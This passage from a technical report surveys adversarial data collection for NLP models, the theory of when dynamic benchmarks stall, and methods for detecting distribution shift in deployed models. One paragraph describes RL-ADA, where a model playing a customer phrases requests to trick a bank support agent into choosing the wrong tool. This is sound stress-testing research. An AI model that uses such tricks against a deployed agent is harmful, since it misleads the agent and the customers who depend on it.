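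Comparisons between models changed more than the estimate for Opus 4.5 did. Its horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's on the old suite, but only one and a half times as long on the new one. Progress also seemed faster, because estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers the new suite better overall.

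METR reran only 14 of the 33 models with old estimates. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others would have taken a lot of work to run. To estimate the trend since 2019, METR combined old estimates for the earliest models with new estimates for the rest, and the doubling time stayed at 196 days. The combined trend assumes that the two suites measure the same thing for those early models, which nobody can now check for the ones that have been withdrawn.

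The mix of tasks can still matter within a single suite. In March, METR (2026) checked how results changed without its public tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons stayed about the same, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40% because it had scored highly on RE-Bench, a group of public tasks. Either contamination or a real strength in that kind of work could produce this pattern.

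## Retraining on adversarial rounds

Adversarial NLI and the hate-speech project also used each round's items to train the next target model. A rising score alone does not show that this works, because the same number of ordinary new items might have helped just as much.

### Adversarial data alone and in a mixture

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments, each with a different target model. Workers had to write questions about Wikipedia passages that the model would answer incorrectly, and each correct answer had to be a phrase in the passage. The target models were BiDAF, which predates BERT, then BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, an older collection of ordinary questions. Workers fooled BiDAF in 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa in 44.0%.

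Each experiment produced 10,000 training questions. The table shows how a fresh copy of RoBERTa scored after training on them, with and without ordinary questions. The scores are F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the human answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training questions | Ordinary test (SQuAD) | Test against BiDAF | Test against BERT | Test against RoBERTa |
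|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD (about 88,000) | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| All of SQuAD, plus all three adversarial sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

Training only on adversarial questions improved scores on every adversarial test but lowered the score on ordinary questions by up to 10.7 points. The drop was larger when the adversarial questions targeted a stronger model. Training on the adversarial questions and SQuAD together removed the drop and gave the best result on every test.

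Adversarial data collected against an older model also kept most of their value for training a stronger one. On questions written to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored almost as well after training on questions that had fooled the much weaker BiDAF (39.9 F1) as after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself (41.0 F1). However, Bartolo and colleagues never retrained a target model between experiments, so their results don't show what happens over successive rounds.

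Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran a study to isolate the effect of adversarial writing (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, 2021). They randomly assigned workers to fool BERT, to fool another language model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

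The researchers built three training sets. For each passage, all three sets contained the same number of questions. The first set contained every question that had fooled BERT, the second a random sample of all attempts to fool BERT, and the third a random sample of the ordinary questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that RoBERTa got exactly right after training on each set. NewsQA, TriviaQA and DROP are existing collections from other sources.

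| Training questions | Adversarial test against RoBERTa | NewsQA | TriviaQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.8 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 24.4 |
| Random sample of attempts to fool BERT | 21.3 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 38.1 |
| Successful attempts only | 21.9 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 34.1 |

Adversarial training usually improved results on adversarial tests but hurt them on other tests. When the researchers trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets, and the gap was more than 10 points on 6 of them. DROP was an exception, but its makers had also collected it adversarially.

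The successful questions were usually worse training data than a random sample of attempts. Workers who earn a bonus for fooling a model stop asking about what it does well. The ordinary test set had 148 questions beginning with "when", while the equally large set of successful questions had 50, probably because BERT was good at finding dates. A training set made up only of questions a model got wrong therefore leaves out much of what the model will have to do.

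Mixing in older data helped less here than it had for Bartolo and colleagues. RoBERTa scored 41.4% on the original questions after training on the successful attempts alone, and 72.6% when the researchers added 23,100 original questions. Training on original questions alone gave 73.5%, so the mixture prevented nearly all of the loss on those questions. But the protection did not extend to all other kinds of question. On NewsQA, RoBERTa scored 33.9% after training on this mixture, compared with 44.2% after training on a mixture of original and ordinary questions.

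### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Both studies tested adversarial data without repeated retraining. Data from later rounds might work better, because annotators have to find new errors once the model has learned from its first ones. Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested this with 20 rounds of natural language inference in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). They used only ten passages from old books, so that a few hundred new items per round would be enough to improve the model quickly.

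Workers wrote hypotheses that either followed from a passage or did not. The experiment had three arms, each with its own workers:

- In the no-model arm, workers wrote hypotheses without seeing any model's answers.
- In the fixed-model arm, they tried to fool the same version of RoBERTa in all 20 rounds.
- In the updated-model arm, they started with that version, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything the arm had collected so far.

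Each arm collected 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed. The training data included hypotheses that failed to fool the model, unlike Kaushik and colleagues' set, which contained only successful attempts.

To compare the arms, Wallace and colleagues trained a model on each arm's data up to each round, always starting from the original RoBERTa. They tested these models on 1,000 new hypotheses about the same passages, minus 21 that people found too ambiguous. Three of the paper's authors wrote 680 of the hypotheses and five other researchers wrote the rest, all without using a model.

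Ordinary data, used in the no-model arm, led through the first four rounds, but its advantage soon levelled off. By round 20, the updated-model arm made 26% fewer errors than the no-model arm, with the fixed-model arm in between. All three pairwise differences were statistically significant. The best model from the updated-model arm scored 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The 26% difference in errors implies a score of about 79% for the no-model arm.

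The updated model also became harder to fool over the rounds, while workers fooled the fixed model at about the same rate throughout. To keep fooling the updated model, workers had to write more complicated sentences. One hypothesis from its last round, about the scientist Michael Faraday, was "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts," whereas a worker in the no-model arm wrote only that his mother's name was Margaret.

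| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed the label check | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of ALBERT after training on the data | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The fourth row shows that fewer answers could be guessed from phrasing alone in the adversarial data. The last row tests whether the items helped only the model they targeted. ALBERT, a newer language model that no worker had tried to fool, also did best when trained on data from the updated-model arm. It made about 16% fewer errors than with ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa.

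Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value in the long run, because more ordinary examples would have added little once the accuracy of models trained on them had levelled off. For a project that can afford only two or three rounds, their results favour ordinary data, which cost less and produced more accurate models at that stage.

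The expert-written test is the best evidence for the advantage, even though some of the experts who wrote it also ran the study. The models ranked in the same order on a second test, which pooled held-out items from all three arms. But two of those arms were adversarial, so this test favoured models trained on adversarial data.

The advantage was also narrow. On MultiNLI and on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on overlapping words, all three arms did about as well as the original RoBERTa. Twenty rounds improved the model's understanding of ten passages but did not make it noticeably better at inference in general. Wallace and colleagues suggest repeating the study with more passages and other tasks.

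### Why progress can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether repeated rounds must keep improving a model even under ideal conditions. In their theory, each case has a single correct answer, annotators find every kind of error the model makes, and data are unlimited. Start with a model h₀ trained on a starting dataset D₀. Each round then has three steps:

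1. Annotators collect a batch B₀ of the cases that h₀ gets wrong, in the same proportions as in the whole population of cases.
2. The researchers mix this batch with the starting data in equal parts, so that D₁ = ½D₀ + ½B₀.
3. They train a new model h₁ on D₁. Its errors form the batch B₁, the next mixture is D₂ = ⅓D₀ + ⅓B₀ + ⅓B₁, and so on.

The theoretical analysis evaluates a majority vote of all the models, because the process does not guarantee that the newest model is good.

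If the learner is perfect, meaning it makes no errors on its training mixture, three models are enough for their majority vote to be correct on every case. The first model may still be wrong about cases that the starting data left out. Those cases go into B₀, so h₁ gets them right, and h₂ gets right every case that either earlier model missed. At most one of the three models is therefore wrong about any case, and the other two outvote it.

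Real learners make some errors even on data like those they trained on. Suppose each model's error on its own training mixture is at most ε, and that the starting data match the population. The first model is then wrong about at most a share ε of all cases. For h₁, half the mixture is the population and half is h₀'s errors, so

½ × (error on the population) + ½ × (error on h₀'s errors) ≤ ε.

Each of these two error rates can therefore be at most 2ε. For h₂, the mixture has three parts, and the error rate on each can be at most 3ε. The vote fails only if at least two models are wrong about the same case:

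- h₀ and h₁ are both wrong in at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of cases.
- h₀ and h₂ are both wrong in at most ε × 3ε = 3ε² of cases.
- h₁ and h₂ are both wrong in at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² of cases.

The total is 11ε². If the starting data differ from the population, the bound has an extra term of 8ε times a measure of the distance between them.

With ε = 0.10, the proof's bound of 11ε² is 11%, which is worse than the first model's 10% and well above the 1% that "order ε²" might suggest. The bound is loose because it lets h₁ have an error rate of 2ε on both halves of its mixture at once, which the inequality above forbids. Applying the limits jointly for h₁ and h₂ lowers the bound to 6ε², or 6%. The guaranteed improvement is larger for better learners. With ε = 0.01, even the 11ε² bound is about 0.1%, a ninefold improvement over the first model.

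Shirali and colleagues then prove that more rounds may not help. For any number of rounds and any weighting of the batches and votes, there is a population and a sequence of models for which the vote's error never falls below ε²/8. With ε = 0.10, this bound is 0.00125, or one case in 800.

An example of their construction uses 800 equally common cases. Each of the first 20 models gets 20 cases wrong, of which one is the same for every model and the other 19 are new each time. The shared case is only a twentieth of each batch of errors, so a new model can get it wrong again and still get 95% of every old batch right. From the 21st model on, each model repeats all the errors of an earlier one, but the mixture contains so many batches that its total error stays within 10%. All the models meet the requirements, yet every one of them is wrong about the shared case, so their vote is wrong about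 it too.

The authors attribute the stall to a kind of catastrophic forgetting, in which models from the 21st on get cases wrong that most earlier models got right. The vote corrects these errors because most of the other models get those cases right. The one case the vote keeps getting wrong is one that no model ever learned.

### Mislabelled items

The result is worse if some labels are wrong. Suppose annotators label a share δ of the cases at random, for example because the cases are ambiguous. No model can predict random labels, so with two possible labels it will appear to be wrong on about half of these cases. Each round then adds these apparent errors to the training data.

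For example, suppose 10% of cases have random labels, and the first model also gets wrong some correctly labeled cases that make up 1% of the total. The model disagrees with half of the random labels, or 5% of all cases, so five-sixths of the error batch has random labels. Mixing this batch equally with the starting data raises the share of random labels in the next training set from 10% to almost 47%. Shirali and colleagues prove that randomly labeled cases keep a substantial share of the mixture for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Meanwhile, the model may get worse at the cases that have a right answer.

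Checking each item with other people should reduce this problem, and the data suggest the check is needed more when the target model is harder to fool. Bartolo and colleagues asked three people to answer each question in their test sets. At least one matched the original answer for 88% of the questions written against BiDAF but only 83% of those written against RoBERTa. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, the label check removed 30% of the hypotheses in the no-model arm and 37% in the updated-model arm. Some of the additional hypotheses removed were probably valid but difficult, so a strict check also removes some of the items the exercise is meant to find.

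*Escaping Collapse* (2025) reports a similar effect in training language models on mathematics and programming problems. When the method directed more labelling effort to harder problems each round, the labeller's accuracy stayed about the same in mathematics and fell in programming. Without this focus, accuracy rose.

### Designs that could avoid the stall

Shirali and colleagues also analyse a nested design. Researchers run three rounds and combine the three models by a vote. They treat this vote as a single model, collect its errors, and use them in the starting mixture for three more rounds. They then do the same a third time and take a vote of the three votes. This takes nine models and reduces the error to order ε³. Shirali and colleagues show that the design cannot guarantee order ε⁴, which one might expect from squaring the error twice.

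When ε, the error of a single model, is 0.10, ε³ is 0.001, but the proven upper limit is 543ε³, or 54%. This limit is lower than ε only when ε is below about 4%. Using the constants in the proofs, the nested design is certain to beat the worst case of the simple one only if ε is below about 0.02%. The result shows that the order in which people combine models and data matters, but it is weak as practical advice, particularly since another layer of nesting would take 27 rounds, more than the 20 that Wallace and colleagues ran.

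Boosting, an older technique for combining many weak models into a strong one, does not stall in this way. After each step, it increases the weight of every case in proportion to how badly the combined model handles it. In the version that Shirali and colleagues analyse, the error after t steps is at most

exp(−(1 − 2ε)² t / 2).

With ε = 0.10, this limit falls below 1% after 15 steps and continues towards zero. But boosting requires exact weights for the whole population, and annotators can supply only examples of errors. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) uses boosting in a related theory, in which a learner chooses a few examples each round and asks for worked solutions to them. The number of rounds the learner needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, apart from smaller factors. This is more evidence that the stall comes from a particular way of combining rounds, although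 worked solutions also give the learner more information than labels do.

### Simulated rounds

A worst case may never occur in practice, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on two existing datasets, CIFAR-10 and SNLI. They first trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the items it classified correctly, so that a model of that size could get every remaining item right. They then trained a series of new networks, giving more weight to the items that earlier ones had got wrong. A program could look up every error, so no annotators took part.

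The simulation ran 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, with varying random starting points for the networks. The vote's error levelled off above zero on both datasets, although zero was possible. On CIFAR-10, runs that were doing badly tended to keep doing badly despite extra rounds.

The researchers also checked whether the bad runs resembled their theoretical example, in which the vote also makes the errors that the models share. They measured this similarity early in each run, and it correlated with the vote's final error at 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI. The vote's error at the same early point did not significantly predict its final error. This supports their explanation, though some of the correlation may arise because the similarity measure itself uses the vote's errors.

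The networks were tiny by current standards, with 40,000 parameters for images and 120,000 for text. The only pretrained part was the text network's word vectors, which represent each word as a list of 100 numbers. A large pretrained model might share fewer errors with its successors, or it might share more because all of its versions would start from the same pretraining.

### Do the theory and the experiment conflict?

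The theory guarantees an improvement within three rounds but doesn't guarantee any after that. Wallace and colleagues found almost the reverse, that adversarial data was less useful than non-adversarial data at first and more useful later, though the two studies measured different things.

The theory gives a worst-case limit for a vote over all models, tested on the whole population of cases. Wallace and colleagues tested single models on ten passages in one run. A worst-case limit allows some runs to do much better, so one successful run cannot refute it.

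The experiment also never came close to the error rate at which the theory predicts a stall. The best model in the updated-model arm was wrong about 15.6% of the test items. If ε is roughly that value, the theoretical floor of ε²/8 is about 0.3%. People were wrong about 6.8% of the items, so disagreement over labels would have stopped progress long before the model reached the floor.

Much of the improvement in the experiment probably came from adding training data, a benefit the theory leaves out. Shirali and colleagues assume unlimited data, so the model is fitted to its exact training mixture and a larger sample would not improve it. In the experiment, each round added only about 350 verified hypotheses to the updated-model arm. With so few, adding more examples with more varied wording could help for many rounds. The training data also included failed attempts to fool the model, which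 may have kept the data closer to ordinary cases than the theory's batches, which contain only errors.

Progress slows in both studies. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because scores on their validation data were starting to level off. It isn't clear whether this was the stall that the theory describes, the limit of what a model can learn from ten passages, or the effect of ambiguous labels. Wallace and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could train one model per round and count the errors that all the models share. A growing proportion of shared errors would support the theory's explanation.

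### Rounds written by language models

Twenty rounds with human annotators are expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models to write the adversarial items. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for natural language inference. A language model writes candidate hypotheses, and the system keeps those that the target model gets wrong. It then discards any item unless three other models all agree with its label.

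The system groups the remaining errors into types, such as mistakes about negation or numbers, and a small program chooses which types to include in the next round of training. After each retraining, the program's reward is based on improvement on difficult items, minus penalties for forgetting ordinary ones and for the amount of data used. The system addresses two of the problems in the earlier studies by mixing errors with original data and by stopping collection of any error type that no longer helps.

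Kazoom and colleagues report that RoBERTa-base's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on Adversarial NLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. The initial MultiNLI score is surprisingly low, given that a larger RoBERTa model scored about 86% on MultiNLI after Nie and colleagues trained it on Adversarial NLI alone. Part of the MultiNLI gain may therefore reflect a weak baseline. Comparing scores only before and after the whole process also can't show whether the improvement stopped after three rounds, as the theory allows.

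Using models as judges imposes a limit that human checkers do not. If all three judges must agree with the label, the system discards every item that even one of them gets wrong. It can find weaknesses of RoBERTa that stronger models have overcome, but it will tend to miss weaknesses that all the models share. These shared errors caused the stall in the theory, and they may be most of the remaining errors when the target model is as capable as its judges.

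*RL-ADA* (2026) also trains the attacker. A three-billion-parameter model acts as a bank's support agent and has to choose the right one of six tools for each request. A seven-billion-parameter model plays a customer who phrases requests to make the agent pick the wrong tool. After each contest, the system retrains the weaker model on a mixture of 70% failures and 30% successes. Progress was not steady, and training stops when the win rates stabilize.

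A stable win rate is a poor measure of progress because both sides change. An agent that wins half its contests with the customer in every round may be improving as fast as the customer, or both may be cycling through the same few strategies. A matrix of scores for every version of the agent against every version of the customer would show which is happening.

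## Measuring shift in what users send to a deployed model

Because users' requests come without reference answers, a team that wants to know whether its deployed model still works has to start from the inputs and pay for labels sparingly. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a reference period in which the model's accuracy is known.
2. Compare new inputs with those from the reference period.
3. Estimate current accuracy without labels.
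4. Label a sample of new inputs.
5. Split any loss of accuracy by cause.
6. Keep testing, with limits that allow for the repetition.

In this invented example, a company's support assistant answers billing questions and technical questions.

| | Share of requests, reference period | Share now | Accuracy, reference period | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Technical | 20% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
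| All requests | 100% | 100% | 84% | 70% |

At first the company doesn't know the values in the last column. The example also assumes that the model is the same in both periods. A company that rents its model from a provider would have to check this separately.

### Choosing a reference period

The reference period should cover the ordinary cycles in the data. A tax-software firm that compares April with July will find a large shift every year that reflects only the season. The firm also needs labels from the reference period, because later steps compare new results with a known accuracy.

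Current data will eventually differ from a fixed reference period, such as the first month after release, even if the model still performs just as well. If the team instead compares each month with the one before, it may miss a slow change because each monthly difference is too small to notice. Running both comparisons takes little extra work, since the team already has the inputs.

Hospitals sometimes have a natural reference period. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions on live patient data but the staff don't see them. The hospital can compare the predictions with what happened to the patients before the model influences their care.

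Any measure of shift also picks up random differences between samples. To estimate their size, the team can randomly split the data from the reference period and compare the two halves. A measured shift has to exceed the difference between the halves to count as real.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The classifier that checks whether two sides of a split are interchangeable can also check whether new inputs differ from old ones. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses such a classifier to find out why a model's accuracy has fallen.

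In the example, the best classifier given only the type of question labels billing questions old and technical questions new. It correctly labels 80% of the old questions and 50% of the new ones, or 65% of an even mixture. The classifier can also help explain the shift. Cai and colleagues trained a model on data from young people and applied it to the general population, and the feature their classifier relied on most to separate the two datasets was age.

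This method assumes that the team sampled both periods in the same way and that the classifier has access to whatever changed. The classifier can also tell the periods apart for trivial reasons. If the company's app starts adding a line such as "Sent from my phone" to every message, the classifier will separate the periods almost perfectly, though the line may make no difference to the answers. The classifier may also learn to recognise frequent users, which the team can prevent by putting all of a user's requests in either the training set or the test set.

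#### MAUVE

Text has no ready-made list of features to compare. MAUVE, a measure that researchers first developed to compare machine-written text with human text, gets around this in three steps:

1. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A program groups the embeddings into clusters and counts what share of the old texts, P, and the new texts, Q, falls into each cluster.
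3. It then forms mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1, and measures how far P and Q each diverge from every mixture. The divergences trace out a curve, and the area under it is the score.

A MAUVE score near 1 means that the two collections fill the clusters in nearly the same proportions, and a score near 0 means that they barely overlap. The score is not a percentage of shared prompts, so 0.54 does not mean that 46% of the prompts are new. It also depends on the embedding model and the clusters, so scores are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way. MAUVE relies on the embeddings to preserve the differences that matter.

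#### Comparing the model's answers

Some shifts are easier to see in the model's outputs. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the department that should receive a support ticket. One of their detectors counts how often the model chose each option in its last 50 decisions and compares the counts with the reference period using a chi-squared test, which tests for differences in frequencies. It caught 95–99% of shifts in how often each option was the right answer. Detectors based on confidence or embeddings missed these shifts. They set its alarm level by simulation to allow false alarms in at most 5% of streams without a shift. The models were small, with up to about four billion parameters, and the test can mislead if the model starts to make different kinds of mistakes.

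#### Shift without harm, and harm without shift

A detected shift does not always reduce accuracy. If billing questions had grown from 80% to 95% of the company's requests, a classifier could have detected the change, but accuracy would have risen from 84% to 88.5%.

Saeed and colleagues decided not to use distance from the reference data to predict errors because some unfamiliar inputs were easy, while the model answered some familiar-looking knowledge questions wrongly with high confidence.

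Concept shift, by contrast, can reduce accuracy without changing the inputs. After the price of a stamp goes up, people may ask about it in the same words as before, so comparing old and new questions will not reveal that the correct answer has changed.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Many classifiers report a confidence for each answer. Averaging the confidences gives a quick estimate of accuracy, but models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead. It uses labelled reference data to choose a threshold t so that

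share of reference inputs with confidence below t = error rate on the reference inputs.

The estimate for the new period is then

estimated accuracy = share of new inputs with confidence of at least t.

The number of inputs above the threshold has to match the number the model gets right, but the model can get some inputs above the threshold wrong and some below it right.

In the example, the error rate in the reference period was 16%, so the threshold must leave 16% of that period's inputs below it. Suppose that 90% of the billing questions and 60% of the technical questions are above it. With the new, even mix, 75% of inputs will be above the threshold, which gives an estimated accuracy of 75%. This is closer to the true 70% than the old figure of 84%. The estimate reflects the change in mix but not the lower accuracy on technical questions, because the model is as confident about them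 as before.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers, after calibrating the models' confidences on the original data. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points.

| New data | Averaging the confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rebuilt test sets | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
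| Online comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Photographs of living things, same subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Photographs of living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |

The last row covers cases such as a model that learned the class "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. New subtypes are common after deployment, for instance when a company launches a product, and an 11-point error in the estimate could hide a serious failure.

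Better engineering cannot remove this weakness entirely, because Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift. Suppose a spam filter flags every message that contains a link. Last year, half of all messages were spam, and 90% of the spam and 30% of the genuine messages had links, so the filter was right 80% of the time. The share of all messages with links has since fallen from 60% last year to 42% this year.

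One explanation is that spam has fallen to 20% of messages, while spam and genuine messages each contain links as often as before. In that case the filter would be right 74% of the time. Another is that people send fewer links, but messages with and without links are each as likely to be spam as they were last year. The filter would then be right 82% of the time. The unlabelled messages look the same in both cases, so a team has to assume one explanation or label some messages.

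ATC also needs a meaningful confidence score for each answer. Saeed and colleagues point out that ordinary chat models don't give one with their free-form answers, so the method is better suited to models that choose among options than to chatbots.

### Labelling a sample

The next step is to label a random sample of new requests using the same rules as in the reference period. Detecting a drop in overall accuracy takes fewer labels than explaining it.

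With 100 labelled requests from each period, the company's drop from 84% to 70% has a standard error of 5.9 points, so it is 2.4 standard errors from zero. But only about 20 of the reference requests will be technical questions. The drop on technical questions, from 60% to 50%, has a standard error of 13 points and could easily be due to chance. For that drop to also be 2.4 standard errors from zero, the company needs about 1,000 labels from each period. Oversampling technical questions would reduce this number, as long as the company weights each type by its true share of requests when it calculates overall accuracy.

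A team that labels a few requests every week can combine several weeks of labels, but old labels may not reflect current requests. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple rule to choose how far back to go. The program estimates accuracy from the latest batch, then from the latest two, four, eight and so on, until two consecutive estimates differ by more than a margin for chance. It then uses the batches from the earlier of those two estimates. If the estimates are 71%, 72%, 71% and 79%, for example, and only the last difference exceeds the margin, it uses the latest four batches. The rule works best if the data stay the same for several batches at a time, because it may not detect a gradual change until it has included too many old batches.

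### Splitting the loss by cause

Once it has enough labels, the company knows that accuracy fell by 14 points. Both the mix of questions and the accuracy on technical questions changed, and how much of the drop is attributed to each depends on which change is calculated first.

If the company changes the mix first, it applies the new shares to the old accuracies and gets 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75. The fall from 84 to 75 is due to the mix, and the fall from 75 to 70 to accuracy. If it changes the accuracies first, it gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82. Then two points are due to accuracy and 12 to the mix.

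Either order is valid. The three points that move between the causes are the extra 30% of requests that are now technical multiplied by the ten-point drop on technical questions, so they exist only because both changes happened. A team should therefore state the order it used or give both results.

Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order by comparing the two sets of accuracies on a mix that both periods share. If p(x) is the frequency of input x in the reference period and q(x) its frequency now, the shared frequency s(x) is proportional to

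p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

This value is large only for inputs that are common in both periods. It is 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.308 for billing questions and 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.143 for technical ones. Scaling these values to add up to 100% gives a shared mix of 68% billing and 32% technical questions.

| Mix of questions | Accuracy on each type | Overall accuracy | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
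| Reference | Reference | 84.0% | |
| Shared | Reference | 80.5% | 3.5 points |
| Shared | New | 77.3% | 3.2 points |
| New | New | 70.0% | 7.3 points |

By this method, 10.8 points of the loss come from the mix and 3.2 from accuracy. Both figures fall between the results of the two simple orders.

Real inputs rarely fall into two clear types, so the team can't list the frequency of each type and instead uses the classifier that tells old inputs from new. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, the team weights each old input by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new input by the probability that it is old. Both weighted samples then approximate the shared mix, and the weighted accuracies go in the middle rows of the table.

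Each of the three losses suggests a different remedy. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with models that use census data to predict whether someone has a job.

- A loss in the first step means that familiar but difficult inputs have become more common. One model had trained on data with too many people aged 25 or under. Giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised its accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.
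- A loss in the middle step means that the same recorded inputs now have different answers. A model from West Virginia was right about 61% of people in Maryland, compared with 70% at home. The researchers had left education out of the data on purpose, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.
- A loss in the last step means that the model does badly on inputs it rarely or never met before. Another model had trained only on people aged 25 or under. Training on people of all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%.

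The researchers had created these shifts, so they knew what the method should find. The method requires labels from both periods, a classifier with accurate probabilities, and enough inputs that occur in both periods. Other definitions of the shared mix give somewhat different numbers, although Cai and colleagues found that their overall conclusions didn't depend much on the choice.

They also used the method to study a technique for making models less sensitive to shift, which trains an image classifier to represent old and new satellite photographs so that another program can't tell them apart. The technique reduced the loss from unfamiliar representations, but old and new photographs with the same representation more often had different right answers. Overall accuracy on the new photographs was no better than with ordinary training. Removing every detectable difference between old and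 new data may therefore not make a model more accurate on the new data.

### Causes missing from the data

In the Maryland example, a difference in education that the data didn't include looked like a change in the right answers. The support company's five-point loss on technical questions could have a similar cause.

Suppose the technical questions are about two versions of a product, and the assistant correctly answers 70% of those about the old version and 40% of those about the new one. If the new version's share of technical questions rises from one-third to two-thirds, accuracy on technical questions falls from 60% to 50%, even though accuracy on each version is unchanged. All 14 points of the overall loss would then come from the change in the mix of questions, but the company can't tell this unless it records which version each question is about.

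Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study how such gaps affect estimates of accuracy. The standard approach reweights old labelled items to match the new inputs. In the example, it matches the types of question and predicts an accuracy of 75% (a 25% error rate), but the true error rate is 30% because the versions don't match. A cause, such as who wrote a text, can be missing because nobody recorded it. Causes can also be missing because a model's numerical representation of the text leaves them out.

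Lin and colleagues propose a limit on how much worse the true result could be:

worst-case error = adjusted error + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

We can calculate the last two terms from recorded data, and the other three describe the missing cause. The table gives their meanings and their values in the product example.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ | How much individual errors vary around the rate that the recorded type predicts | 0.346 |
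| ν | How uneven the weights on the old items are (1 if they are all equal) | 1.25 |
| C_Y | How much of the remaining variation in errors the missing cause explains | 0.183 |
| C_D | How much more uneven the weights would be if they included the missing cause | 0.632 |
| ρ | How closely the cause's effects on errors and on weights go together | 1 |

The product of the five terms is 0.05, so the worst-case error rate is 30%, which here is also the true rate. In practice a team doesn't know C_Y, C_D or ρ. Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out a known feature, measuring how much difference that makes, and assuming that the unrecorded causes are about as strong. This is an educated guess, since an unrecorded cause may matter more than any recorded one.

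Lin and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using competition problems from the MATH collection. They predicted its performance on two altered versions of the problems, one that changes surface details such as the numbers and another that changes the reasoning a solution needs. The standard adjustment overestimated performance on both, and by more on the version with changed reasoning. They expected that the original problems were already in GPT-4.1's training data, so contamination may account for part of the overestimate.

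They also compared several ways of representing the problems as numbers. With older language models such as BERT, the representations of the original problems and those with changed reasoning were almost the same, while with GPT-4.1 they clearly differed. A shift detector built on the older representations would probably have missed a change that makes problems much harder.

### Testing again and again without false alarms

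Monitoring means testing repeatedly, which produces false alarms that people soon learn to ignore. If nothing changes and a company runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on a fresh sample every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether the model's error rate or another measure of risk has risen significantly, so a harmless shift need not cause an alarm. They also replace ordinary confidence intervals with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that is extended as data arrives. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is at most 5%, however often the company checks.

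The following simple version shows the idea. Suppose the company's error rate in the reference period was 16%, and it will tolerate up to 21%. It labels 100 random requests a week. After week k, it calculates the average error rate ē over all the requests so far and a lower limit for the true rate:

lower limit = ē − √[ln(20k(k + 1)) / (200k)].

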